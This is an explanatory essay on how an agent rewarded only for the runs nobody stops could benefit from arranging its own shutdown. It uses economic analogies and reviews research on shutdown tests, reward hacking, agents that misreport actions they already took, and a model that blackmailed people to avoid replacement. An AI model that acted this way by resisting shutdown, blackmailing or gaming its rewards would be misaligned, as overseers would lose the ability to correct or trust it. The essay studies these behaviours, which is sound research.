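Hahm and colleagues found that selecting the highest-scoring of several answers also amplified brand promotion, sexist claims and statements favouring the model's own survival. When they removed the link between answer quality and the word, the share of answers containing the word stopped rising. Two reward models designed to resist such accidental links held the share to 59% and 67%. However, the trained model then beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, against more than 90% for a method that let the word spread completely. The model had no plan to influence its training. The researchers built the link in deliberately and leave open whether ordinary training would produce one.

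In systems that rewrite their own software, interference with feedback can also persist. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit the altered components, so the damage can build up. An agent may also act without waiting for approval. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes language-model agents that ask permission for something they have already done and, if a person refuses, report that they couldn't do it.

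## The same problem in economics: persuasion, performance pay and audits

Prosecutors, drug companies, fund managers and taxpayers can also influence when others check their work and what they find. How much they gain depends on how the evaluator judges them. A judge who knows how a prosecutor gathers evidence can allow for it, which limits what the prosecutor can achieve. An evaluator who applies a fixed formula does not adjust for this kind of influence.

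The warehouse packer's employer applies a fixed formula, the average over the days he stays at work. An employer who knew about his arrangement with the colleague would infer from every absence that the belt had jammed.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must then by law report the full result.

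If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts the guilty 30%. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation that gets him the most convictions incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

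The judge gains nothing from this investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, so she is still right about 70.

The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions. To see why, take each possible result s of the investigation, multiply its probability by the probability of guilt after that result, and add up:

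Σ P(s) × P(guilty | s) = Σ P(guilty and s) = P(guilty) = 0.3.

The judge's beliefs therefore have to average to the 30% she started with. Here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. An unriggable learning process obeys the same rule. If she convicts a share c of defendants and is at least 50% sure of guilt each time, then 0.5 × c can't be more than 0.3, so c can't be more than 0.6. A judge who insisted on being 90% sure would convict at most a third of defendants.

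Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor can produce any spread of beliefs that averages back to the starting point, but whether a spread helps him depends on how the judge responds. If she set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same for every investigation and he would gain nothing. He gains because her verdict changes abruptly at 50%. He raises her estimate of guilt to just over 50% for some innocent defendants, and he loses nothing by making her surer that the rest are innocent, because she would have acquitted them anyway.

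An overseer who reasoned like the judge would not overvalue the arm that presses the button after tails. She would estimate U_N at 10 if the button stayed unpressed and at 0 if the arm pressed it, so her estimate would average 5, the same as when the agent only watches. But under the compensation term f, the agent is credited with 10 whether or not the arm presses the button.

### Hiding bad results

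The prosecutor in this example can't conceal what he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite Brady v. Maryland, the 1963 US Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. They also show that being allowed to stay silent wouldn't help him, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he reports.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100, and the seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. If he says there are at least six, they conclude that there are exactly six, so he can't do better than state the true number. Economists call this *unravelling*.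 The seller with the fullest box speaks up first, which makes silence look worse for the seller with the next fullest, and so on down to the empty box.

The proof in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) uses the same averaging rule that limits the prosecutor. A salesman can always disclose exactly what he knows, so he chooses a vaguer report only if it makes the buyer think at least as well of the product as the full truth would. But the buyer's estimates must average out to the product's true average quality. If some reports left her with too high an opinion, others would have to leave her with too low an opinion, and the salesman would never choose those. So every report he makes leaves her with the same opinion as the full truth would.

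This argument requires the buyer to notice when the salesman holds something back. In a variant of Milgrom's model, she can take in only a few of his many pieces of data. He then reports the best ones, and she assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those.

The packer's absences are harder to interpret than a blank label on a box, because the inspector sometimes has good reasons for sending people home. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) credits Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with showing that unravelling may fail in such cases. If buyers aren't sure a seller has evidence, a seller with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

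Suppose the inspector sends the packer home on 20 days in 100 for reasons unrelated to the belt. The belt jams on 40 of the other 80 days, and the packer gets himself sent home each time. His employer knows all this but can't tell the two kinds of absence apart. The packer would have packed an average of 70 parcels a day on the 20 unrelated absences and 40 a day on the 40 when the belt jammed. The employer therefore credits him with (20 × 70 + 40 × 40) / 60 = 50 parcels for each day he is away.

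On a jammed morning he prefers this credit of 50 to packing 40, so he keeps hiding his bad days. But his average is (40 × 100 + 60 × 50) / 100 = 70, which is no more than he would get by being honest. The 10 parcels he gains on each jammed day are offset by the 20 he loses on each genuine absence. If other packers worked there and never arranged to be sent home, they would lose 20 parcels for every genuine absence because of the same suspicion, with no gain to offset the loss.

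Disclosure costs can also prevent unravelling, but only if they are high enough. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that managers can all disclose in equilibrium exactly when no manager's disclosure cost exceeds how much more their information is worth than the worst possible information. In Grossman's example, if certifying a box cost as much as three apples, sellers with one or two apples would stay silent.

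Senders can also run extra tests in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei note that companies have to register some drug trials in advance but can run others after approval and withhold the results. They cite a count showing that only 41% of the 4,209 trials that had to report results to US regulators in 2018 and 2019 did so within the one-year deadline.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei's *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) gives an example in which a receiver chooses action 0 if the probability of the good state is below one third, action 3 if it is above two thirds, and action 2 in between. The sender's payoff equals the number of the action. Suppose this probability starts at 20%. A sender who could commit to a single test would choose one that raises the probability to one third in 60% of cases and otherwise rules out the good state, for an average payoff of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. But once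 the probability is one third, he would like to run a perfect test in private and disclose the result only if it is good, because a good result would get him 3 instead of 2.

A receiver who suspects this treats his silence as bad news and may no longer choose action 2. If she knows how many extra tests he can run, he can remove her suspicion by running that many uninformative ones and showing her all the results. If she is uncertain enough about the number, he can't, and his ability to hide results leaves him worse off in every equilibrium than if he had been able to commit. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds other conditions under which the sender still gets the full benefit of commitment, because the receiver allows for what he would have concealed.

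### Stopping when the evidence is good enough

An applicant who has to publish every result can still choose when to stop collecting them. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that tests a drug and a regulator who approves or rejects it. Results arrive continuously, and both sides see them. The company wants approval whether or not the drug is good. Suppose the regulator loses as much by approving a bad drug as she gains by approving a good one, so she is indifferent between approving and rejecting when the drug is 50% likely to be good. If the company can apply only once, it applies as soon as the probability reaches 50%. It gives up if the probability falls so low that further testing isn't worth the cost.

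Suppose again that the probability that the drug is good starts at 30%. If testing is free and takes no time, the company gives up only when the drug is certain to be bad. The final probability must average 30% across all cases, so it reaches the 50% needed for approval in 60% of them. The company does as well as the prosecutor, although he could design his investigation and the company can only decide when to stop. If testing is costly and the company gives up at 10%, the probability reaches 50% in half of all cases, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. Out of 100 drugs, the regulator then approves 50, of which 25 are bad, and the company abandons 5 good ones.

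A regulator who can ask for more evidence will demand a higher standard. If testing were free and she approved only drugs that were 90% likely to be good, she would approve a third of all drugs. But when testing is costly, a higher standard also makes the company give up sooner, so it abandons more good drugs. Henry and Ottaviani find that both the regulator and the company do better if she commits to a somewhat lower standard than she would otherwise demand, because this encourages the company to keep testing. If testing is very costly or delay does great harm, society may be better off still when the regulator can't ask for more, even though the company then applies as soon as it has enough evidence for approval.

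The regulator in this model always knows how strong the evidence is. Suppose instead that she approves any drug as soon as more than half of the patients who have taken it have recovered, and that patients recover half the time with or without the drug. A company that can stop testing whenever it likes has a 50% chance of passing after one patient and a 92% chance of passing within 99 patients, and it is certain to pass eventually if it can keep testing forever. The averaging rule doesn't limit the company here, because the regulator only compares a number with a threshold and doesn't form a belief about the drug.

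### Fund managers who look skilled

Investors often judge fund managers by their reported gains and losses. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) studies funds that publish these figures but not how they invest. The manager typically receives 2% of the fund each year and 20% of any return above a benchmark.

A manager with no skill runs a fund that holds 100 units of money, and he wants to report a gain of 10%. For 10, he sells a promise to pay 110 if an event with a one in eleven chance happens during the year. The price is fair because the expected payout is 110 / 11 = 10. If the event doesn't happen, the fund keeps its 110 and he can report the gain. Otherwise, the fund owes everything it has and closes. In practice, the promise is an option, a contract that pays its buyer if, for instance, a share price falls below some level.

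The fund therefore gains 10% with probability 1/1.1, or 10/11, and otherwise loses everything. It survives five years with probability (10/11)⁵, or about 0.62. The table shows 1,000 such funds, each starting with 100 and betting independently. For simplicity, the benchmark return is zero and the values are before fees.

| Years | Funds still open | Value of each open fund | Average over all 1,000 funds |
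|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 909 | 110 | 100 |
| 5 | 621 | 161 | 100 |
| 10 | 386 | 259 | 100 |
| 20 | 149 | 673 | 100 |

Anyone who averages over the open funds finds a return of 10% a year, though the managers as a group have earned nothing. For a single year,

E[value | fund survives] = 110, but E[value] = (10/11) × 110 = 100.

The first of these is the compensated agent's score, E[U_N | no press; a₁], with "the fund survives" in place of "no press". The bet offers a 10/11 chance of winning 110, and averaging over only the surviving funds values it at the full 110. The manager doesn't need an arm, because a bad result closes the fund by itself.

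However, the manager's pay is less generous than the agent's. He collects his bonus only if the fund survives, whereas the agent receives the survivors' average even after somebody has stopped it. If the manager aims for a return of 50% instead of 10%, his expected bonus for the first year rises from 1.8 to 6.7. But the fund survives less often as the return he aims for grows, so his expected bonus can never exceed 20, a fifth of the fund's true value, while the agent's score has no such limit.

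Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can imitate any record of excess returns in this way, without knowing how a skilled manager produced it. His chance of success is at least 1 divided by the total growth he imitates. In their example, a skilled manager beats a safe return of 5% by 10% a year for ten years and earns over $80 million from a fund that starts with $100 million. An imitator can expect to earn more than $40 million. It makes little difference to investors whether the imitator means to deceive them or has mistaken luck for skill.

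The usual reforms change this very little. A *high-water mark* allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, but the imitator's fund grows every year until it collapses, so he always qualifies. Investors could also hold back the bonus until the end. In the simplified example, five yearly bonuses are worth about 9.1 to the imitator on average, while a single bonus after five years is worth 20% of 61 with probability 0.62, or about 7.6. The delay reduces his average pay by only about a sixth, because the fund's reported growth makes up for most of the risk that it won't survive. Requiring him to put his own money into the fund doesn't deter him if he cares only about his average wealth, because the fund is making a fair bet and he loses nothing on average. A manager who dislikes risk could reduce it by opening several funds that make independent bets.

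A penalty large enough to deter the imitator would also deter a skilled manager, assuming the skilled manager could earn the same return on his own money. Suppose a manager has to deposit 20 for every 100 in the fund, and he loses the deposit if the fund collapses within five years. The imitator has a 62% chance of a bonus of 12.2 and a 38% chance of losing 20. His expected gain and expected loss are both about 7.6, so he just breaks even, and any larger deposit would keep him away. A skilled manager would also only break even, because his bonus of 12.2 equals what he could have gained by investing the 20 himself. The assumption about returns may not hold if his method needs a large fund to work.

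An investor who reasons like the judge is harder to fool. Suppose one manager in ten really gains 10% every year and the other nine imitate him. Of 1,000 managers, 100 skilled ones and about 559 imitators are still in business after five years. The investor therefore puts the chance that a surviving manager is skilled at about 15%, and expects a gain of 1.5% next year instead of 10%. After ten years the chance is still only 22%. This reasoning protects the investor but makes it hard for a skilled manager to prove himself by his record. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), the article that grew out of the working paper, concludes that delayed bonuses and clawbacks (rules that make managers repay past bonuses) won't stop the gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies. Competitors may then copy what skilled managers reveal.

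### Audits that the agent can't schedule

In other settings the evaluator can pay to find out the truth. Economists call this *costly state verification*, after a model that Robert Townsend published in 1979. In a simple version, a borrower's business earns either 100 or 40, with equal probability, and only he sees which. He owes 60. If he pays it, the lender doesn't audit him. If he reports that he earned only 40, she audits him at a cost of 10 and takes everything she finds.

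This borrower can cause an audit whenever he likes, just as the agent can cause a press, but it doesn't help him. If he earned 100 and reports 40, the audit leaves him with nothing, while paying what he owes would have left him with 40. What he keeps after an audit depends on what the lender finds, not on the average earnings of borrowers she didn't audit. But this arrangement is expensive, because half of all borrowers really do earn 40. The lender therefore pays for 50 audits per 100 borrowers, and every one confirms an honest report.

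She can save most of this money by auditing at random. Suppose she audits each low report with probability a. A borrower who earned 100 and reports 40 keeps 60 if she doesn't audit him and nothing if she does, so lying is worth (1 − a) × 60 to him on average. Honesty is worth 40, so an audit rate of one third is enough to make lying unprofitable. The borrower must not be able to influence or foresee the draw, since anyone who knew no audit was coming would lie. Random audits also rely on heavy penalties. If the law let a caught liar keep 20, the lender would have to audit half of the low reports instead of a third.

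Economists have found that, in very general circumstances, the best audit scheme is partly random and rewards people when an audit confirms their reports. The reward makes honesty more attractive, but it also gives honest people a reason to want an audit. If they can attract one, the evaluator pays for audits from which she learns nothing. Similarly, an agent whose payoff for shutting down is too high tries to get itself stopped.

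In Brzustowski and Erlanson's *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (2024), someone divides a good among people who all want as much of it as possible, and she can audit only a few of them. Her best scheme is to audit selected people at random and deliberately give some people a different amount than she ideally would, in order to keep everyone honest.

Random audits create a further difficulty, because if every borrower is honest, the lender has no reason to pay for an audit once a low report arrives. But if she stops auditing, borrowers who earned 100 will start to lie. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. An audit costs 10 and catching a liar brings in an extra 60, so if the lender decides case by case, an audit is worth its cost only when at least one sixth of the low reports are lies. In equilibrium, 10 of the 50 borrowers who earned 100 lie, and she audits a third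 of the 60 low reports.

| Lender's rule, per 100 borrowers | Borrowers who lie | Audits | Lender's income after audit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never audit | 50 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Audit every low report | 0 | 50 | 4,500 |
| Decide after each report | 10 | 20 | 4,800 |
| Bind herself to audit a third of low reports | 0 | about 17 | about 4,833 |

The last two rows have the same audit rate, but in the last row the lender announces it first and can't go back on it. (Strictly, she should announce slightly more than a third, so that borrowers prefer honesty.) Borrowers stop lying and are no worse off, and the lender pays for fewer audits. Michael Maschler analysed this advantage in the 1960s, and game theorists now call it *inspector leadership*.

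To keep her word, the lender must keep paying for audits that she knows will find nothing. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, study a solution for governments that can't commit to an income tax audit policy. The government lets a manager make the audit decisions and pays the manager according to totals that anyone can observe. This can achieve as much as full commitment would. The government can't achieve as much by keeping the decisions and committing itself to the same totals. Like Schelling's punishers, the manager carries out the policy because doing so has become worthwhile. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet, in *Decentralized Deterrence*, use Italian audit data to estimate the loss from decentralised enforcement compared with a policy set in advance.

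These methods can't simply be transferred to a stop button, because an audit shows how the work went without ending it. Suppose the packer's employer picks at random which days count, and counts an absence as zero parcels. The packer stops arranging to be sent home on jammed mornings, because that now lowers his average from 70 to 50. But he loses 100 parcels whenever the inspector sends him home on a good day, so he has a reason to hide his worn boots. The employer had left those days out of the grade to avoid giving him that reason. Similarly, an agent scored on randomly chosen runs, including those in which somebody stops it, wouldn't build the arm but would again have a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.

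To avoid both problems, the employer would have to check the belt whenever the inspector sends the packer home, and credit the packer with the 100 or 40 parcels he would have packed. This combines Slepnev's compensation at the moment of the press with Townsend's audit, which establishes the amount. If the penalty for arranged absences were large enough, the employer could check only a random share of these absences.

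## Whether the argument applies to AI systems as they are built

Developers don't write a utility function for a language model, let alone add a compensation term to one. They train a neural network to predict text, then adjust it with human feedback and rewards for finishing tasks. The finished model need not contain anything that corresponds to U_N, U_S or an average over the runs that nobody stops. The agent at the coin toss may therefore not resemble any AI system that anybody will build.

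### Models that may not maximise anything

Commenters on LessWrong made this objection in 2025, in response to the online resources for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The 2015 model assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. The usual justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions, such as not being circular, chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. One commenter answered that people, companies and language models all fit these conditions badly. Finding the best action takes computation, and a true maximiser would need more of it than the universe can supply. If such agents worked well, evolution would presumably have produced some.

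Defenders of the theory said that nobody has a better one, and compared it to Newton's theory of gravity, which is still useful despite known gaps. But physicists know where Newton's theory fails, while nobody has a comparable rule for when an agent will behave like a maximiser.

The more persuasive defence is that agents will come closer to the theoretical model as they become more capable. An agent with circular preferences will pay a little for each trade around the circle and end up with what it had at the start. A very capable agent would notice this and have a reason to make its preferences consistent, whether or not its designers wanted that. Another commenter thought developers could train against this tendency, and guessed how much effort it would take. Suppose that each time the length of the tasks AI systems can do doubles, the effort needed to keep them correctable also doubles,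 while total training effort grows by half. After ten doublings, correctability would take up (2/1.5)¹⁰, or about 18 times, its present share of the effort. He considered that manageable, but put the chance of the problem getting much worse at 15% or more.

The two sides also disagreed about what today's models show. Arbital had predicted that an AI would by default start looking for ways to avoid shutdown once it understood that it was a program on a computer that people could switch off. A critic pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, seemed to understand this, and doubted that anyone expected it to fight its own retirement. One defender replied that a sensible agent wouldn't attempt a plan bound to fail, and that models often recognise when they are being tested. Both points may be true, but they make the prediction very hard to refute, since compliance no longer counts against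 it. Another defender gave an explanation that is easier to check. On this account, models in 2025 could handle tasks of about two hours, while goals worth protecting from shutdown take months to pursue, so resistance should grow as models become able to handle longer tasks.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines a more formal reason to expect resistance, given by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed perfectly in training. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent can shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. For every reward function that favours shutdown, swapping two of its rewards produces one that favours the other state, provided the agent is patient enough. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to choose shutdown. The objection is that training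 teaches general lessons. Just as a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, a model that has learned to honour requests to stop may honour them in new situations.

All of these arguments concern what goes on inside the agent. But managing the news is rewarded as long as something selects behaviour by its average result over the cases that nobody stops. The training process can do this even if the model itself maximises nothing.

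### When training leaves out the stopped runs

Suppose developers test a coding agent on 100 tasks. It completes 60, and in 30 of the 40 failures a person steps in and takes over. If the developers leave out every run with an intervention, because such runs say little about what the agent can do alone, its success rate is 60/70, or about 86%. A second agent completes 70 tasks, and nobody interrupts its 30 failures, so it gets 70%. Developers who go by these figures will pick the worse agent. In symbols, they are comparing

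E[success | nobody intervenes; agent],

which is the compensated agent's score with "nobody intervenes" in place of "no press". The same average arises if they drop interrupted or flagged runs from the data they train on. This is an inference from the theory, but researchers have seen a similar effect with a much simpler kind of interruption, a limit on the length of a model's answers.

To train a model to reason, developers commonly have it write a group of answers to each problem. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. An answer that reaches the length limit stops before it gives a result. Developers can count it as wrong, which seems unfair because the answer might have come out right, or *mask* it, so the model learns nothing from it.

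The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares these choices. Its starting point is that, when cut-off answers count as wrong,

overall accuracy = P(answer finishes) × accuracy of finished answers.

If developers mask the cut-off answers and leave them out of the group's average, training optimizes only the second factor. That factor can rise while the product falls, as in this invented group of 16 answers to one problem.

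| | Right | Wrong | Cut off | Accuracy of finished answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 9 | 5 | 2 | 64% | 56% |
| Later in training | 8 | 1 | 7 | 89% | 50% |

The Skywork researchers saw this pattern when they trained a model with 7 billion parameters under a limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With full masking, the accuracy of finished answers rose, but overall accuracy kept falling and the limit cut off more and more answers. They wrote that this seemed to be "a form of reward hacking", or exploiting a flaw in the reward. When they counted cut-off answers as wrong instead, overall accuracy rose. Later, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which few answers reached, the masked model was still no more accurate than the others.

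The formula suggests how this can happen without any planning. When the model finishes a wrong answer, training makes similar answers less likely. A wrong answer that runs over the limit has no such effect, so training shifts the model away from finishing with a wrong answer and toward not finishing.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a related effect in coding models. The more cut-off answers the researchers masked, the faster the answers grew toward the limit, and with full masking performance rose quickly and then declined. Masking can also fail without distorting the average. In a training run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, it removed so many long answers that too few remained to compare, and learning stalled.

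A length limit isn't oversight, because nobody decides to stop the model, and the same remedy doesn't suit both. The Skywork team counted cut-off answers as failures, so the model learned to write shorter answers, which suited the team. Counting human interventions as failures would train the model to avoid human intervention. Developers can accept the first incentive but not the second, for the same reason that the packer's employer couldn't simply count his absences as zero parcels.

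*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* tests a compromise that masks a cut-off answer only if it hadn't already gone wrong and wasn't repeating itself. Training became more stable and ended with better performance than with full masking or none. The equivalent for runs that people interrupt would be to work out how well each one was going when they stepped in. This is the same kind of check as the employer's on the conveyor belt, and it would take much more work than reading a word count.

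### Learning algorithms and interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied in 2016 how interruptions affect what an agent learns. In their set-up, overseers sometimes override the agent's actions. They do so more reliably as training goes on, but never so constantly that the agent can't explore. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents and restates their definition, under which an agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

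Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Suppose a robot can take a short route worth 10 or a detour worth 7, but overseers interrupt it half the time on the short route and make it do something worth 0. Q-learning counts only the best available action, so it assigns the short route a value of 10 and the robot takes it. A similar algorithm called Sarsa counts the action that actually follows, including any the overseers force. It assigns the short route a value of 5, so the robot learns to take the detour to avoid the overseers. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning ignores interruptions if it explores enough. They also showed that Sarsa doesn't ignore them, but a modified version does.

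In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues (2017) turned the problem into a small test in which the agent can disable its own off-switch. They add that policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly toward higher reward, aren't safely interruptible without modification. This finding is the less reassuring one, because developers mostly train language models with methods derived from these.

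Leike and colleagues suspected that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether it learns about the best possible behaviour, as Q-learning does, or about its own current behaviour, as Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt (2021) gave a counterexample in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. A version of Sarsa that looks ahead to the action it would have chosen next, instead of the one the overseers imposed, still learns about its own behaviour but ignores interruptions as Q-learning does. Methods that use only total reward, such as evolution strategies, don't ignore interruptions. They can learn to avoid places where overseers step in, or actions that prompt them to.

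Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning's goal leads to the behaviour that would be best if none of the agent's chosen actions were modified. In the coin example, the agent therefore values tails at what it could earn by carrying on, so it has no reason to build the arm. This means Q-learning treats the press as the do-operator does, not as the compensation term does. It also has the do-operator's drawback that an agent that ignores interruptions won't prepare for them. Nor will the agent learn to avoid damaging itself in ways that change which actions it can carry out.

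The result depends on overriding the agent's actions while its training continues. If pressing the button ends the training run, the agent loses the reward it would have collected afterwards. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that switching off learning when the button is pressed doesn't solve this, and proposes letting the agent continue in a simulation where it believes it is still earning reward. Whether such an agent would build the arm would depend on the simulation. If the simulation continued from a coin that had landed tails, the agent would gain nothing by building the arm. If it gave the agent the typical reward of uninterrupted runs, it would recreate the compensation term.

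### The dispute over shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to the summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to allow the shutdown, o3 got around it in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when an instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

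In *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) suspected that the instructions did not make clear to the models which one took priority. At Google DeepMind, they built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times in each condition.

| Conditions | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the instructions | 7% |
| Instructions ask it to allow a shutdown | 84% |
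| Instructions also put shutdown ahead of the maths and explain how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The low figure in the first row partly reflects a strict standard that counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless exploration. Gemini's written reasoning supports the idea that it was confused. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply after the advance warning, that reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clarified instructions also worked in all 500 runs on each of o3 and o4-mini. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that these instructions would work everywhere, and they don't rule out a mild preference for survival. They argue that small changes in wording affect this test too strongly for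 it to measure such a preference.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a will to survive, and agreed that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to finish the task. But they didn't think confusion explained everything, because some models still resisted after being told that shutdown took priority. Moving that instruction from the user's message to the developer's, which models are supposed to give more weight, increased resistance. Gemini had sometimes taken the easy maths problems as a sign that the maths wasn't the real task, but using harder problems made almost no difference.

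The remaining disagreement is about how much a drive to finish tasks matters. One commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what theorists had predicted, and that developers can add an instruction for each bad behaviour they think of but won't think of all of them. One of the investigators answered that a goal from the prompt is much less worrying than one the model carries from task to task, because developers can put limits in the prompt too. Another commenter raised an Anthropic experiment that is harder to explain this way, because most models in it resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement even when nobody had given them an explicit goal.

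*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that Palisade studied a single task in which resistance did no harm, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results, but they don't explain the results away.

A model that resists shutdown because stopping would leave its task unfinished is like the agent whose shutdown payoff was too low. It gets nothing for being stopped, so it has no reason to arrange a shutdown, as the packer's trick requires. Palisade's test couldn't have revealed the trick either, because the shutdown came at a fixed point in the series, however well the model was doing.

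### Training models to be neutral about shutdown

Researchers have also tried to train agents to have no preference about how long they run, as Thornley proposed. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. (2025) began with simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models.

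The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. Collecting a coin on attempt i earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, a is the number of earlier attempts with that length, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ is below 1, so the reward shrinks if the agent keeps choosing the same length. With two lengths, 32 attempts and λ at 0.9, an agent that always takes the long run and collects the best coin earns about a fifth of the full reward by the last attempt, and about half on average. An agent that picks a length at random each time and then takes the best coin averages slightly more than the full reward. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, choosing at random is the best it can do.

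This reward measures success only against runs of the same length. Suppose a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4. The neutral agent collects 3 on average and the ordinary agent collects 4, yet both get the maximum score for what the paper calls usefulness. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and the ordinary agent would collect 100. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test separately.

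For language models, the later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaces the grid with multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts that offered good and bad options for a short run and a long one. They tested the models on 500 new questions of a different kind, each offering a way to make early shutdown less likely. Accepting the offer raised the expected score but lowered the average score for every run length, so a neutral agent should turn it down.

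| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Chance of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The second row is the most interesting because training had covered only choices with certain outcomes. Random guessing would have moved both models toward 0.5, but Qwen went well below that and Llama moved further away from it. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to keep it running, and training cut how often it tried from 91% to 47%. The reductions are large, but a model that still tries to influence its overseer in almost half of all cases isn't neutral. The researchers measured the probability of each answer to a written question and didn't watch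 an agent at work, so it remains open whether the effect would carry over to long tasks with real tools.

One of the control tests is close to the example of the coin and the arm. In this test, influencing shutdown raised both the expected score and the average score at each run length, and the trained Qwen model favoured doing it, as Thornley's theory predicts. Llama had learned a broader reluctance to influence shutdown, even when it would have gained by every measure. The test can't show which score Qwen was following, because both favoured the same choice. To find out, researchers would need questions on which the averages at each length favour influencing shutdown and the expected score doesn't. These could use the same multiple-choice format, with a coin toss and an arm that carries a 1-unit penalty.

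No AI system in these experiments, the shutdown tests, or the studies of length limits was observed trying to raise its score by arranging for people to stop it after bad results. The Skywork model came closest, but it was stopped by a word limit rather than by people.
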